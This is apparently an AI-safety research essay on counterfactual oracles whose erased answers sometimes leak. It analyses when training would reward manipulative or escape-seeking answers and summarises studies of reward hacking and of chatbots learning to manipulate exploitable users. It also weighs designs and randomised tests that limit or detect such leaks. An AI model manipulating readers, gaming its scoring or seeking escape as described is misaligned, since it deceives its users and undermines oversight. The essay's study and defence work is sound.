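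Rare but enormous rewards behave differently. The escape message loses 0.79 points when nobody reads it and earns 1,000 when it leaks. At a leak rate of 0.1%, sending it gives the highest average score, by about 0.2 points. But if an oracle sent it in 500 scored episodes, there would be a 61% chance that none of them leaked. In that case the oracle would lose points every time, and training would probably remove the message long before a leak occurred. If a leak happened early, however, the huge reward could entrench the message at once, unless the algorithm caps or rescales rewards.

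Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average. On a live question, all the answers in a group face the same outcome. If one of them leaks and makes the event easier to predict, the others score better too, so most of the gain cancels in the comparison. The oracle would gain almost nothing by moving a probability from 0.9 to 0.904. An exaggerated answer that comes true could still score above the group's average, because it fits the changed outcome better than the honest answers do. This follows from the arithmetic of GRPO, not from an experiment with leaks.

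### Selection among models can reward influence across episodes

Operators often train several versions of a model, or save several checkpoints, and keep whichever scored best. Because this selection uses the total score, it can favour a model whose earlier answers made its later questions easier, even if every training update ignored such effects.

In a 2019 online exchange, a participant called Ofer described the extreme case of an algorithm that leaves a network unchanged when it succeeds in an episode and randomises all its weights when it fails. The network that remains after many episodes will be one that keeps succeeding, possibly by using today's answer to make tomorrow's task easier. Wei Dai replied that online gradient descent, which updates the network after every episode, shouldn't have this effect, because each update moves the network away from weights that lower the current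 score to raise a later one. Ofer agreed, and later added a retraction to the original comment, saying that the argument didn't seem to apply to common practical learning algorithms. Ofer still thought it applied to evolutionary algorithms, which copy and alter the models that perform best.

Paul Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward within an episode. For other algorithms, he suggested asking whether training would be more likely to produce a policy with some worrying property. Ofer's algorithm clearly would be more likely to produce a policy that raises future rewards, since only such policies last.

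Evan Hubinger, another AI-safety researcher, suggested that a network that gives weight to later episodes might be simpler or easier to find, even if training never rewards doing so. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a strict episode boundary, after which nothing counts. When that boundary is blurred, as it is for a system whose answers affect the real world, a model that plans ahead within an episode might naturally keep planning past its end. Wei Dai doubted that such planning would survive gradient descent, which should keep making the model more short-sighted, and noted that a supervised oracle needn't plan over several steps at all. His reply is convincing where looking ahead makes the oracle's current answers less accurate, but the updates don't push against looking ahead when it leaves accuracy unchanged.

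Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of selection in simple environments. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step. In the second, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect.

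With ordinary gradient-based learning, both learners almost always ignored the future benefit. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the same learners, with the same rewards, often sacrificed current score for later score. More frequent replacement made this more common. It happened even when replacement followed every step, which gave selection a time horizon no longer than the learners' own. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation is responsible, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too and is already collecting the benefit.

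A control experiment with Q-learning supports this explanation. Without any selection among learners, 10 of 30 runs ended up mostly cooperating. These runs needed a contrived start, with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without this setup, the learner always ended up defecting.

Krueger and colleagues also proposed context swapping as a remedy. It rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that each one's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. In the two simple environments, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level without selection, although ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news recommender with 20 learners, selection made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster, and context swapping didn't noticeably help.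 Selection increased the change only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and reduced it among less accurate ones.

Selection is poor at detecting a small leak in a counterfactual oracle's training. Suppose operators compare a plain and a slanted checkpoint at a leak rate of 0.30%, each on its own 10,000 scored questions. With the same figures as before, the slanted checkpoint wins about 58% of the time, not much better than chance. At a leak rate of 3%, it would win about 98% of the time.

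But the leak rate doesn't limit influence across episodes, which can work through the answers that people are meant to read. Suppose one version of the oracle serves one country for a year and another version serves a second country. If the first version's public forecasts make that country's markets calmer, its hidden forecasts will be more accurate, and the operators will keep it even though no hidden answer leaked. If both versions served the same country, both would benefit equally, so selection wouldn't favour either. Context swapping relies on the same idea. For operators who choose among long-running models, this influence seems a bigger concern than a leak of 0.30%.

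### Rare exploits that a model can recognise

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a language model learns to manipulate users when only a small minority of them are exploitable. The researchers trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users tell a chatbot therapist about temptations such as violence or drug use. Some users are "gameable" and reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the rest prefer sound advice. The conversation contains hints about the type of user, such as a remark that the person is gullible or depends on the chatbot.

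Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round, they collected ratings of the model's latest replies and trained it toward the well-rated ones and away from the badly rated ones. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful plans, while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of users. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares of gameable users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model's scores no longer differed from those of the original.

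This result is alarming, but a 2% share of gameable users differs from a 2% leak rate. The model could recognise the gameable users, so encouraging them reliably increased its reward without risking bad ratings from other users. If it had been unable to tell users apart, and a harmful reply had lost as much reward with ordinary users as it gained with gameable ones, manipulation would have increased its average reward only if more than half of users were gameable. A leak that occurs at random resembles this second case.

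Leaks may not be spread evenly across questions, though. Suppose the server returns stored replies only for questions about one topic, which make up 1% of the total, and 30% of the hidden answers on that topic leak. The overall leak rate is still 0.30%. But if the oracle can learn a separate style for that topic, the push toward slanting matches the noise after about 44 scored questions on it, or roughly 4,400 scored questions in all, compared with 440,000 when the same leaks were spread evenly. The average leak rate can therefore be a misleading guide to what training will pick up.

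### How often an exploit has to pay

More recent experiments study reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. None of those described here trains a counterfactual oracle or varies the share of hidden answers that leak. The closest is *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which examines how often an exploit must earn reward before a model adopts it.

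Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model on maths problems, with a second language model judging whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they calculated what they call the exposure of 14 such patterns. Exposure is the number of answers per training step, multiplied by the share of answers in which the starting model produces the pattern and by the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. The model produced these patterns by itself only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so they planted them through fine-tuning, usually putting each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples.

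In the 36 main runs, each with 300 steps of 256 answers, the model took up an exploit 12 times. The first exploit was always the pattern with the highest exposure, while the judge's error rate alone predicted it in only 6 of the 12 cases. The delay before a pattern took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, and each pattern received between 234 and 804 rewards during that time. No exploit appeared in the runs without planted patterns.

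The plain and slanted reports suggested the same relationship, with the leak rate in place of the judge's error rate. If 0.30% of hidden reports leak and an oracle starts by slanting one report in a hundred, it would need about 7.8 million scored episodes at that starting rate to collect 234 rewards for slanting. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a few maths experiments, but it agrees with the earlier calculation that an oracle learns slowly from small leaks.

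No pattern in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded answers per step. The runs stopped after 300 steps, so they don't show that lower exposures are safe. A pattern that started at 0.5 rewards per step would need 468 steps to collect 234 rewards at that rate.

Exposure determines how fast an exploit can spread, but not whether training favours it. Lyu and colleagues note that a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. In four of their later runs, the winning pattern fooled the judge on 61% or 69% of problems, while the model's honest success rate on these hard problems began at around 17%. Training would have favoured honest attempts over a trick that worked only 1% of the time and otherwise earned nothing. Likewise, at the switching point, training favours an oracle's manipulative answer only if it does better than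 the average answer.

Difficulty also mattered, as training produced exploits only on hard problems. Even an exposure of 9.4 had no effect on easy ones. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. If only one of eight answers earns a reward, its advantage is about 2.5, but if six earn it, each gets only about 0.5. A model would probably learn to exploit a leak most easily on questions where honest forecasts usually score badly.

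Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, show that exposure at the start isn't the only factor that determines how soon a model learns to exploit a loophole. They trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with known loopholes, and in each of 325 runs they recorded when the model began exploiting one in at least half of its attempts. A model that exploited the loophole more often at the start didn't always reach this point sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task, and it varied between repeated runs with identical settings. Reordering the tasks could nearly double the time to reach this point. These results don't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who kept the training procedure the same across runs, but they do mean that one training run without manipulation is weak evidence that the next will also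 have none.

Training can also move a model towards exploiting a flaw before its behaviour shows it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a score, obtained by probing the model during training, that rises before frequent hacking begins. When the score was about 0.55, sustained hacking followed within about 20 steps, while at 0.15 it took more than 60. The score predicted later hacking even among checkpoints that still rarely hacked. Honest answers halfway through training therefore don't show that the oracle has learned nothing from the leak.

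### What a pretrained model already knows

A serious objection to relying on slow learning is that a language model may already be able to influence readers before it is trained as an oracle, because its earlier training data included a great deal of persuasive writing. If so, it hardly matters that a leak of one in a thousand is too small to teach it this skill.

A model that knows how to exploit a flaw may still not do so. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or cheat on by rewriting the file that checked the solution. Cheating was possible on every puzzle, but six of eight off-the-shelf models didn't learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, of which 1.2%, or fewer than 200, happened to be cheats.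 When reinforcement learning resumed, two of the models went on to cheat on 80–90% of puzzles at their peak. A third, Llama-3.1-8B, still hardly cheated.

In a further experiment, three smaller models were fine-tuned on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models fine-tuned on the 5% set were the last to start cheating. The percentages describe what the models had seen before reinforcement learning, not how often cheating was rewarded, so they aren't leak rates. The results do suggest that a model's initial tendencies can matter more than the opportunities it meets in training.

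Released models may already have such tendencies from earlier reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling model that went through further reinforcement learning, and finds substantially more reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks. Models can also learn exploits without changes to their weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five recent models played text games that contained a planted exploit. When a model had a memory across games, it tended to continue hacking once it had started. An oracle that has no memory between episodes and can't see its scores couldn't learn this way.

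The objection covers two different cases for a counterfactual oracle. In one, persuasive writing is only a habit. If a pretrained model slants one in 10 of its reports instead of one in 10,000, reinforcement learning can begin to strengthen the slant about a thousand times sooner. A habit that doesn't reduce accuracy would also persist through training under perfect erasure, because the score doesn't penalize it. Closing the leak would then stop the habit from growing but wouldn't remove it.

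In the other case, the model wants a high score and understands its situation. It could reason that hidden answers sometimes leak and choose a manipulative answer even if it had never been rewarded for one. Its choice would depend on what it believes about the leak rate and the switching point, not on how many leaked episodes it saw in training. This could happen even after supervised training, which gives no reward for influence. Oesterheld and colleagues caution that, on new questions, a model may pursue a different objective from the one training encouraged.

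The objection therefore defeats the argument that a leak is harmless whenever it is too small to affect training, but it doesn't imply that the leak causes the manipulation. If an operator finds manipulative answers at a leak rate of one in a million, the oracle almost certainly didn't learn them from the leak, and a leak rate of zero might not have prevented them.

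## Designs that limit what a leak can do

Operators who can't close every leak can still limit what an oracle gains from one. A single shared random draw and a ban on repeated questions close some leaks. Supervised updates don't reward influence when the oracle outputs a number. Other designs change how steeply the score falls with error, which answers the oracle may give, or what it learns from.

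### Scoring rules with steeper stakes

Oesterheld and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that for yes-or-no questions, given any leverage and any target error above zero, some proper scoring rule keeps the score-maximising report within that error of the actual probability.

The proof uses an exponential curve, such as G(p) = e^(Kp). Under any smooth rule, the error equals the leverage times the ratio of the curve's steepness to its curvature. For this curve, that ratio is 1/K at every probability, so a larger K means a smaller error. At a leverage of 0.1, the Brier score leads the oracle to overstate the concert's chance of selling out by 4.5 percentage points. The exponential curve with K = 20 reduces that error to half a point.

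The drawback is that the stakes now depend heavily on the true probability. Misreporting by a given amount costs the oracle e^(Kq) times a constant, where q is the true probability, so the same mistake is far more expensive near 90% than near 10%:

| K | Error at a leverage of 0.1 | Cost of a misreport at 90%, relative to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 5 times |
| 10 | 1 point | 3,000 times |
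| 20 | 0.5 points | 9 million times |

A network trained with K = 20 would learn a great deal from questions with answers near 90% and almost nothing from questions with answers near 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody would pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy when the answer is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half.

Their Theorem 6 shows that no choice of curve can avoid this indefinitely. For a fixed leverage, the ratio between stakes in any rule that guarantees a small enough error must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among probabilities between a quarter and three-quarters. But the theorem's minimum ratio is much lower than the exponential rule's ratio. At a leverage of 0.1 and an error of 0.5 points, the minimum is below 1, which is no constraint, so a more even rule might achieve that accuracy. For an error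 of 0.05 points, the minimum is over 2,000.

Perdomo and colleagues reduce the gap in their setting by adding a penalty that makes the loss more curved. Oesterheld and colleagues reject the penalty for oracles because the resulting scoring rule is no longer proper, so it would reward misreporting even without a leak.

A steeper rule seems least necessary when the leak is small. At the audited oracle's leverage of 0.00096, the Brier score already keeps the error on a yes-or-no question below 0.05 points. The exponential rule's curve rises throughout, so any remaining incentive is to make the event more likely. For a bank run, the operators would want the mirror image, e^(−Kp). Neither version helps with written reports, and Theorem 5 doesn't extend to questions with three or more outcomes.

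### Short lists of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle. Its answers are never erased, so people always read them, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards. For protection, the operators limit the oracle to a list of answers, none of which could plausibly persuade anyone to release it. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the operators would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

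If the list names the companies on a stock exchange, the operators can ask which share will do best over the next week. For a list of n companies, the reward might be (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the rank of the chosen share, so the oracle gets 1 for choosing the best performer and 0 for choosing the worst. The design also suits questions that have no automatic answer. To learn which research project to fund, the operators could fund the one the oracle names and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. The drawback is that they have to fund a second project that nobody recommended.

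Since people always read the answer, the oracle can still promote whatever it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely. They recommend questions whose answer doesn't depend on whether anyone knows it, or at least questions where publishing the oracle's answer doesn't change which answer is best.

Splitting a long answer into short ones can undo the protection. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each if they can score and shut down the first before asking the second. If they can score only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, since both gain if the whole message works. A single oracle that maximized its total score over many questions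 could also spread a dangerous message across its answers.

Armstrong and O'Rorke limit an oracle to a short list of permitted answers to exclude escape messages, and such a list would also make a small leak in a counterfactual oracle less dangerous. With thirty-two permitted answers, the oracle has far fewer equally accurate options to choose between than it would when writing a long report, and the operators can consider in advance how each answer might affect a reader.

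Near-ties remain, but they matter less. In the earlier example, being named in public adds ten percentage points to North's chance of growing fastest and five to South's. At a leak rate of 0.30%, that five-point difference gives North an average advantage of only 0.015 points. The oracle therefore names North over a likelier South only when South's lead is smaller than that.

Rounding a probability also shortens the list of possible answers, but it doesn't reduce the average error. At a leverage of 0.01, the best report for the concert is 90.4%, which rounds to the honest 90%. If the honest answer were 90.3%, the best report would be about 90.7%, and the oracle would answer 91%. Across many questions with honest answers near 90%, about four rounded answers in ten change by a full point, which averages to about 0.4 points per question, the same as without rounding.

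### Removing readers from the oracle's model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which a system learns about the real world but plans in an altered version of it. The system uses machine learning to build a model of the real world, and the designers specify the alterations. The system works out which action would do best in the altered world, then performs that action in the real one. In the paper's example, a game with two dice, the altered version has a red die with a six on every side.

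The paper includes a counterfactual oracle among its applications. For an oracle, the natural change is to have it plan as if nobody will read its answer, so that the answer has no effect on the world. In the original design, a leaked answer can raise the reward the oracle receives. The altered oracle's expected reward includes no such gain, even if every answer leaks, so the leak rate no longer determines the strength of the incentive.

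Leaks can still spoil the model. Suppose people read every forecast for the company whose baseline profit is 6, and the learning system attributes all the profit to the company, including the part caused by the forecast. After a forecast of 6, the company earns 7.8. The system never identified the forecast's effect, so deleting that effect changes nothing. The forecasts therefore drift up towards the self-fulfilling 10.5, much as those of two separate oracles did, although the oracle had no incentive to reach it. Occasionally erasing answers for real would let the system compare profits with and without a forecast. If it learned the baseline only from erased episodes and 1% of those answers leaked, it would settle at about 6.02.

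The approach also requires a planner with a model that engineers can edit. A language model trained end to end has no obvious causal arrow to delete. If operators trained the planner itself by reinforcement learning on real scores, leaked answers would earn reward again, no matter what its planning model left out.

### Training that ignores what the answers cause

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Scientist AI whose training never uses the consequences of deployment. The system, called the Predictor, learns from a fixed set of records to estimate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement given those records and a prior. Nothing that happens after people read an answer may affect the objective, the updates or the choice among checkpoints, so the operators can't keep whichever version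 proved most accurate in use.

Training on resolved questions doesn't determine whether a model will forecast what happens if its answer is released or what happens if it isn't. Bengio and colleagues resolve this by treating a released prediction as an intervention, meaning an action that sets a variable from outside. For instance, the Predictor has to estimate how likely a sell-out would be if the operators released a forecast of 95%. To teach it about such effects, Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy cases in which predictions influence outcomes and adding the results to the records.

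For the invented company, the Predictor would estimate that releasing a forecast of o leads to a profit of 4.2 + 0.6o. Separate software, called the Scaffold, then searches for a forecast that stays correct after release, in this case 10.5. If several forecasts qualify, the Scaffold selects one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm.

The formal version of the training rule is a symmetry called consequence-invariance. It covers every relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails on every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if a predictor and its relabelled version always get the same loss and have matching chances of each update. An objective that favoured predictors for bringing about more heads would break the symmetry.

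Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a position on a line that moves one step left or right at a time. If the forecast chance of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the position towards 10 by forecasting 75% when it is below 10 and 25% when it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this. Swapping left and right doesn't change the prior, so any pull to the right at position 5 requires an equal pull to the left at position −5. The symmetry does permit steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

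Consequence-invariance requires exact equality for every permitted relabelling, so a reward for consequences in one update out of a million violates it just as a reward in every update does. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and hard to certify from behaviour, and they suggest it may eventually need a relaxed version.

The design also has substantial drawbacks. The Predictor can't learn from live use during a training run, and its developers wouldn't start from a pretrained language model. They would first have to convert ordinary text into records that distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true". Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion must achieve, but not how to do it.

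### The bound on dangerous predictors

The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues is less strict than the requirement. It concerns a harmful event H that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's own estimate, would raise the odds of H too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing the answers that pass the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with releasing none.

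Now sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The bound holds because the share of dangerous predictors within each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the overall probability is an average of those shares. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

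Nobody can compute either factor directly, so confidence in the bound depends on the arguments that both are small. For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users to allow such harm. If each misjudgement independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

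They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so tiny almost entirely because the illustration does. A single habit of underrating emotional harm could produce all 10,000 misjudgements, and if one random predictor in a million had the habit, R_shell would be at least about one in a million. Their appendix notes a similar possibility, that the rarity can collapse if harmful errors point in directions where many predictors have equal loss.

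The theorem also doesn't cover small errors. A predictor that gave the concert a 90.4% chance when the honest answer was 90% wouldn't count as dangerous. The wider safety argument assumes that the ideal Bayesian answers would be safe to release behind the guardrail.

### What a little feedback would do to the bound

If a small reward for consequences got into training, C_bad would grow. R_shell would stay the same as long as the loss bands did, because it describes predictors before training. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, and they acknowledge that a large value would be unsurprising if there were such a signal.

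Their appendix breaks the bound into finer parts. Within one band, the share of dangerous predictors at step t is at most

exp[ K(t) + K_μ + log N − dΨ ]

Here dΨ measures how rare a harmful pattern of errors is among predictors with similar loss, N is the number of such patterns, and K_μ measures how much the random starting weights favour them. K(t) measures how well anything visible to training, such as the gradients, can identify a dangerous predictor. A reward for consequences would increase K(t).

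The refined bound can weaken abruptly because K(t) depends on the most revealing feature available to training, however little training relies on it. If a leaked signal occasionally identified a dangerous predictor with certainty, K(t) could jump so high that the bound ruled nothing out, even though the signal had hardly affected training. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the quantity that matters is the average extra weight that training gives to dangerous predictors, which can grow gradually.

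Even a small leak can have a large effect over many updates. The paper gives no figure for a small leak, but if each update raised the odds of a dangerous predictor by 0.1%, relative to others with the same loss, the odds would be about 2.7 times higher after 1,000 updates and about 22,000 times higher after 10,000. With R_shell at one in a trillion, the risk after 10,000 updates would still be tiny. After 30,000, the multiplier would exceed ten trillion, and the bound would no longer limit the risk. The effect therefore depends as much on how long a weak signal lasts as on how strong it is, although in practice noise or a loss of accuracy could cancel part of it.

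The design also permits feedback through later datasets. After people observe the effects of a deployed prediction, they may add those observations as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a new training run. Each run treats its records as fixed and gives no reward for having influenced them, so the requirement still holds. But the new records describe a world that the earlier predictor helped to shape, and because the theorem covers only one run at a time, it doesn't limit how far a series of runs could drift.

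Two shortcuts would make this worse. If engineers started each run from the previous run's weights, R_shell would have to describe those weights instead of random ones, so any dangerous tendency that an earlier run had strengthened would carry over. If they kept whichever line of predictors had produced the best results in use, they would again be selecting for consequences.

### Reporting a set of answers

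When several forecasts would each be correct after release, the Scaffold has to choose one. Heitzig's oracle avoids the choice by reporting a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance.

Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability if it declines to answer. Someone who hears C may settle on any smaller set C′ within it and act on that. Heitzig therefore requires C to contain exactly the probabilities that could result:

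C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Several sets may satisfy this equation. The oracle reports the smallest, which exists by the Knaster-Tarski theorem. A computer can find it by starting with f(∅), adding the result of announcing each subset of the values found so far, and repeating. If the announcement doesn't affect the event, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

In Heitzig's worked startup example, the founder's chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle declines to answer, and announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number the true chance. The smallest set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few scattered values up to 0.40. It omits 0.8 and 0.9 because repeated forecasts starting from 0.4 drift down towards 0.1. Heitzig also offers a wider version that must include every self-fulfilling number. It runs from 0.10 to 0.90, so it doesn't favour any of those numbers, but it gives the founder very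 little information.

The result is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. The interval then runs from the outcome when the oracle gives no answer to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasts would reach starting from that outcome, provided that higher forecasts never lower the outcome and that announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing the numbers in it. For the company with a baseline of 6, the interval is 6 to 10.5, where 6 is the counterfactual oracle's answer and 10.5 is the ordinary oracle's.

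The smallest set can also leave out what an operator most needs to know. In the bank example, depositors would make a forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run come true. If the chance is 10% when the oracle declines to answer, the smallest set contains only 10%, and the operator would need the wider version to learn that a panic could sustain itself.

Taking away the choice also depends on how the operators train the network that predicts reactions. To find the set, the network has to predict the effects of many announcements that the oracle never makes, so no outcome will ever test those predictions. Heitzig lists how to estimate these effects as an open question. The untested predictions could steer the search towards one set or another without lowering the network's score, just as an oracle can choose among equally accurate reports without lowering its own. Heitzig guards against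 this by blocking any training signal from passing back through the search's choice. If a little signal got through, the network could gain from influencing the announcement.

### Where counterfactual answers mislead least

Heitzig's objection to counterfactual questions is only as serious as the effect that reading the answer has on the outcome. If no answer would move the outcome by more than m, a correct counterfactual forecast is off by at most m when people read it. At a leak rate of ε, switching from one hidden answer to another moves the expected outcome by at most 2εm. Questions with a small m therefore give the most accurate public forecasts and also minimize how much the choice of answer can change the outcome through a leak.

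A counterfactual warning can be useful even when m is large, because people can choose whether to act on it. Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening if nobody sees a forecast, and a forecast of p leads people to take precautions that lower the chance to 10% − 0.5p. The only single forecast that stays correct after release is about 6.7%, and it is correct only because people respond to it. With the same assumption about ranges as before, Heitzig's interval would be 5% to 10%. A counterfactual oracle answers 10%, the risk if everyone carries on as usual, and someone deciding whether to pay for precautions needs that number.

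## Measuring how much the answer moves the outcome

Operators can estimate how much the hidden answer affects the outcome without knowing where the leaks are or trusting the oracle. In some scored episodes, they replace the hidden answer with one drawn at random, let everything else run as usual, and check whether the outcome depends on the draw, which it can do only if the answer leaks. This is a randomised trial with the hidden answer as the treatment. Its main weakness is that small leaks take a very large number of episodes to detect.

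### Why the oracle's own record doesn't show a leak

Comparing the oracle's past answers with what happened doesn't show whether the answers influenced the outcomes, because accurate answers match outcomes either way. In the company example, a plot of profits against the predictions scored on them gives a straight line with a slope of 1 both for a trained oracle with perfect erasure and for one whose answers are all public. Yet the first oracle has no leverage, and the second has 0.6 per unit.

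Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that more data of the same sort doesn't help. If a predictor always gives the same prediction for the same facts, no record shows what would have happened to a case under a different prediction. They illustrated this with US census data on income, to which they added a known effect of the prediction on the outcome. Even with 200,000 cases, a linear model trained on both the facts and the prediction attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. When they switched to a new predictor, this model did worse than one trained on the facts alone.

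Adding even a little random noise to the predictions solved the problem, because the model could then separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the facts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) also uses interventions to detect such effects. It calls an outcome performative if the outcome depends causally on both the features of a case and the prediction made about that case.

### Replacing the answer with a random one

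The operators of the company oracle could test for leaks by replacing its prediction with a random number whenever erasure occurs. A generator outside the oracle picks either 0 or 25, independently of the company and the oracle's prediction. The number goes into the same log and passes through the same servers to the same scoring machine as a prediction would, and nobody who handles the file knows about the swap. If companies with 25 on file later earn more than companies with 0 on file, by more than chance explains, the number must have leaked.

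Dividing the gap in average profit by 25 gives the leverage per unit. If the generator draws from many values instead of two, the estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to profits against draws:

leverage ≈ Cov(F, r) / Var(r)

where F is the profit and r the random answer. The audited oracle with four leak routes had a leverage of 0.00096, so filing 25 instead of 0 would raise its companies' average profit by 0.024.

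The closest published method is in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013). They add a little random noise to a live system's published predictions, then test whether its later predictions depend on the noise. In a pilot, they took about 100,000 records from a search engine's classifier and simulated feedback in half of them, using half a dozen rules that let a high prediction raise later data. The method recovered the rough shape of this feedback. That is encouraging, but they had planted the feedback themselves, so the pilot doesn't show that the method can find a leak nobody expected.

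*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains that adding more noise to a live system makes feedback easier to measure but makes the published predictions worse. Erased answers largely avoid this tradeoff because nobody is supposed to read them, so operators can file numbers as extreme as 0 and 25. But these episodes can't train the oracle in the usual way, since the answer on file isn't its own. Some caution is sensible with questions such as bank runs, where a random forecast of 90% could do harm if it leaked.

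The test covers only what happens to an answer after the swap. Traders may be able to infer the oracle's answer from how long it took to write or from the web searches it made, and the test misses this because the random answer leaves no such traces. To detect tampering with the scoring machine, operators would need a separate check in which a second program scores the same answers. Two oracles that drift together from 6 to 10.4 would correctly pass the test, because neither one's hidden answer can move the outcome.

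### How many episodes the test needs

Suppose n scored episodes get one answer and n get another. Let Δ be the difference between the outcomes the two answers would cause if people read them. At leak rate ε, the average outcomes of the two groups differ by εΔ. If outcomes vary from episode to episode with standard deviation σ, the measured difference has standard error σ√(2/n).

Experimenters commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For that, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives

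n ≈ 15.7σ² / (εΔ)²

The table uses σ = 0.5, the largest possible value for a yes-or-no event, and Δ = 1, which means the event is certain if people read one answer and impossible if they read the other.

| Leak rate ε | Scored episodes per group | All episodes per group, if erasure occurs in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 390 | 39,000 |
| 1% | 39,000 | 3.9 million |
| 0.1% | 3.9 million | 390 million |

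Detecting a leak rate ten times lower takes a hundred times as many episodes. At 500 questions a day and a 1% erasure rate, testing both groups for a 1% leak would take about 43 years. These figures assume Δ = 1, the largest possible effect. If the choice of answer moved the event's probability by only ten percentage points when people read it, every figure in the table would be a hundred times larger. Experiments with millions of participants exist, but on large platforms. *Outer Limits* (2026) mentions a Facebook experiment with 61 million people on how messages affected voter turnout.

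Operators can reduce the number of scored episodes they need by removing variation they can predict. Wager and colleagues show that subtracting the expected result before comparing the groups makes the estimate more precise. In the company example, baseline profits run from 0 to 25 with a standard deviation of 7.5, so detecting the audited oracle's difference of 0.024 would take about 1.5 million scored episodes per group. If subtracting a forecast of each company's profit cut the standard deviation to 1, about 27,000 would be enough. The forecast can even be the oracle's original one. A bad forecast makes the test less precise but doesn't bias the result, because the draw is independent of the forecast.

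Splitting the questions by topic helps when leaks are concentrated. In the earlier example, the overall leak rate was 0.30%, and all the leaks came from a topic that makes up 1% of questions. With the table's values of σ and Δ, a test across all questions needs about 436,000 scored episodes per group, while a test on that topic alone needs about 44. Splitting also keeps opposite effects from cancelling, as they might if high forecasts make bank runs more likely and accidents less likely. But an operator who tests a hundred topics at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing leaks.

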